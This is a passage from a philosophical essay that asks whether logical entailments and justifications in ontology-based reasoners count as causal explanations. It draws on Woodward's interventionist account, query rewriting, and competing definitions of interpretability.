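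| rain ⇒ wet | Rain makes the road wet. |
| sprinkler ⇒ wet | The sprinkler makes the road wet. |
| wet ⇒ slippery | A wet road is slippery. |

If only water makes this road slippery, we can deduce from a slippery road that it is wet. But the causal rules go from wet to slippery, so the deduction doesn't explain why the road is wet.

Eelink and colleagues argue that predicting the effects of interventions requires knowing why things happen. For example, if a sprinkler is only ever turned on by a sensor that detects sun, a running sprinkler is a reliable sign of sun. But if someone turns it on by hand on a cloudy day, a knowledge base with the axiom that the sprinkler runs only in sunny weather would wrongly entail that it is sunny. We can tell from the causal rules that turning on the sprinkler wets the road but does not change the weather.

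Someone could label an ontology's axioms this way, but many aren't about causes. The axiom that every professor is a researcher describes how a university classifies its staff, and being a professor doesn't cause Mike to be a researcher. Whether it still explains why he counts as one depends on whether there are non-causal explanations, which Strevens denies and many other philosophers accept. So the flagpole example shows that entailing a conclusion isn't enough to explain it, but leaves open whether some entailments do explain.

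### Explaining the output instead

Ceylan and colleagues have a good reply. They write that the facts about Matthew explain why the query holds "over the knowledge base", and they don't claim that Matthew brought a professor to the university. Explaining the system's answer is also different from explaining the pole's height. A record of the pole's shadow may well have made the system report that the pole is ten metres tall, even though the shadow didn't make it that tall.

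James Woodward's account of explanation gives us a way to test this. On his account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must affect E only through C. A causal explanation has to include the actual value of C and a general relationship between C and E, and it has to show how E would have differed if C had been different. For instance, the electric field around a long charged wire depends on the wire's charge and shape, so an explanation of the field should include both. It shouldn't include the wire's colour, because painting the wire wouldn't change the field.

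We can apply the same test to the world and to a system that has only the axiom for deriving heights from shadows, or only H1 for salt:

| Intervention | What happens in the world | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|
| A screen cuts the shadow short, and someone updates the record. | The pole is still ten metres tall. | The system no longer reports that it is. |
| Workers saw the pole in half, and nobody updates the record. | The pole is five metres tall. | The system still reports ten metres. |
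| The witch leaves the salt alone, and the record of the hexing is gone. | The salt still dissolves. | The system no longer reports that it does. |

The records of the shadow and the hexing are therefore causes of the system's output, so the justification correctly cites them. This is a strong defence of step 3 if we read that step as a claim about the output.

The complete set of justifications for an answer also meets Woodward's requirements, because it lets us predict whether the answer would still follow after any set of statements is deleted. A single justification only partly meets them, since deleting one of its statements may leave another justification intact.

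These predictions also depend on the software. Woodward's theory allows for relationships that hold only within limits, such as Hooke's law, which describes a spring until someone stretches it too far. Suppose the hiring system saves its answers overnight. If someone deletes A3 in the morning, the system will keep returning Alice until it refreshes the saved answers. A system with a time limit might return nothing, even though the knowledge base entails an answer. Software can fail in these ways even though entailment, as a relation between statements, can't, so someone has to check step 1 of the argument.

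### The same answer by different steps

The reply assumes that if the system derived its answer from certain axioms, those axioms are among the answer's causes. This is usually right in Woodward's sense of "cause", but an axiom can be a cause without being a step in the computation.

Software often rewrites the ontology and the query as an ordinary database query before it looks at the data, as Bienvenu and colleagues describe. For the hiring ontology, a query for everyone who is hired becomes a search for anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

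- The database lists them as hired.
- They are qualified, and the database lists them as an AI expert.
- They are qualified and publish in an AI field.
- They are qualified and work in an AI field.

Alice meets the third condition. The database finds her by matching A1, A3 and A4, without using T1 or T2 and without concluding that she is an AI expert. The software had already used T1 and T2 to rewrite the query. If the company changes T1 and the software rewrites the query again, the output may change, so T1 is a cause of the output. Changing T1 has no effect while the software keeps using the old rewritten query.

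The justification still correctly lists what Alice's answer depends on. But a proof that includes the step "Alice is an AI expert" would be a poor account of this computation, because the system never took that step.

A similar problem arises when a conclusion about Alice has two justifications, one through her publications and one through her work. Philosophers discuss a case in which Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock arrives. Billy's throw broke the bottle, though Suzy's would have broken it otherwise. Similarly, the reasoner may have used A3 even though A7 would have supported the same conclusion, and only a record of the run would show which fact it used.

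Philosophers disagree about how much such details matter. Those who think explaining something means describing its mechanism would compare a set of justifications to a drug trial, which can show that a drug leads to recovery without showing how it works. Carl Craver has called a famous model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it didn't specify the molecular mechanisms that open and close channels in the cell membrane. Others reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better, or at least no worse.

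Ceylan and colleagues are closer to the second group, since they see it as an advantage that justifications don't depend on a particular proof technique, but this doesn't help an engineer who has to find out why the system missed an applicant.

### What people mean by "interpretable"

Many researchers in knowledge representation treat entailment as a kind of explanation. Mahmood and colleagues write that a justification answers the question "why is P true". They object that justifications don't address what the user wants to know, which is often why one thing is true and not another. They therefore adapt Lipton's account of contrast, replacing his causes with justifications. As a result, their method could explain why one flagpole is taller than another by comparing their shadows.

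Chari and colleagues call early expert systems "inherently explainable" because these programs could list the rules they had executed, not because deriving a conclusion explains it. MYCIN's history tree supports their claim, but a justification that software finds afterwards doesn't. For interpretability, they borrow Gilpin and co-authors' definition, the "science of comprehending what a model did", which also concerns the system's operation. They want explanations to cover the knowledge the system used as well.

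Confalonieri and Guizzardi think current methods for explaining AI focus on *how* a system makes its decisions and often neglect *why*. They hope ontologies and other curated knowledge can help fill this gap. MYCIN's tetracycline rule supports their view, because even a complete record of the program's operation would leave out the reason for the rule.

However, they use "why" for different things. In one paper, they give causal and counterfactual explanations as examples of what is missing. A related paper, *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, by Confalonieri and Guizzardi, also cites complaints that current methods fail to provide "logical reasons". The flagpole example shows that a logical reason need not be a causal one. Some counterfactual questions, such as whether a trained model would have rejected Alice if her postcode had been different, don't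 require an ontology. Curated knowledge is more useful for judging whether the postcode should have mattered.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "interpretability" more narrowly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define their field as the search for explanations of neural networks that are "model-level", "ontic", "causal-mechanistic" and "falsifiable". Such explanations are about the network itself, describe real structures and causes inside it, and can be refuted. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), uses "interpretability" as shorthand for the scientific study of neural networks. That definition excludes description-logic reasoners, which aren't neural networks. If we extend the idea to other software, a log of the reasoner's steps would qualify because it describes how the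 reasoner works, but a list of sufficient facts and axioms would not.

Part of this dispute is about what "interpretable" means. Suppose a neural network trained to imitate the hiring reasoner has given the right answer after every edit to the knowledge base that anyone has tried. The justifications predict its answers as well as they predict the reasoner's. Even if they agree about every test result, someone who cares about what the answers depend on may call the network interpretable, while someone who wants to know how it computes them will not.

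But they might also disagree about what the network will do after an edit that nobody has tried, which is a question of evidence. A mathematical proof can show that the reasoner's procedure gives the right answer for every knowledge base in its language, so the only remaining question is whether the code follows the procedure. The only evidence about the network is the tests run so far. This is an advantage of systems that reason from an ontology, and a better reason to call them interpretable than the fact that their answers are entailments.

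The claim that ontologies can be used to answer "why" questions is likewise partly empirical. We can call T1 a "logical reason" for hiring Alice without investigating anything, but we can't determine from the ontology or the reasoner's code whether the company acted on it.
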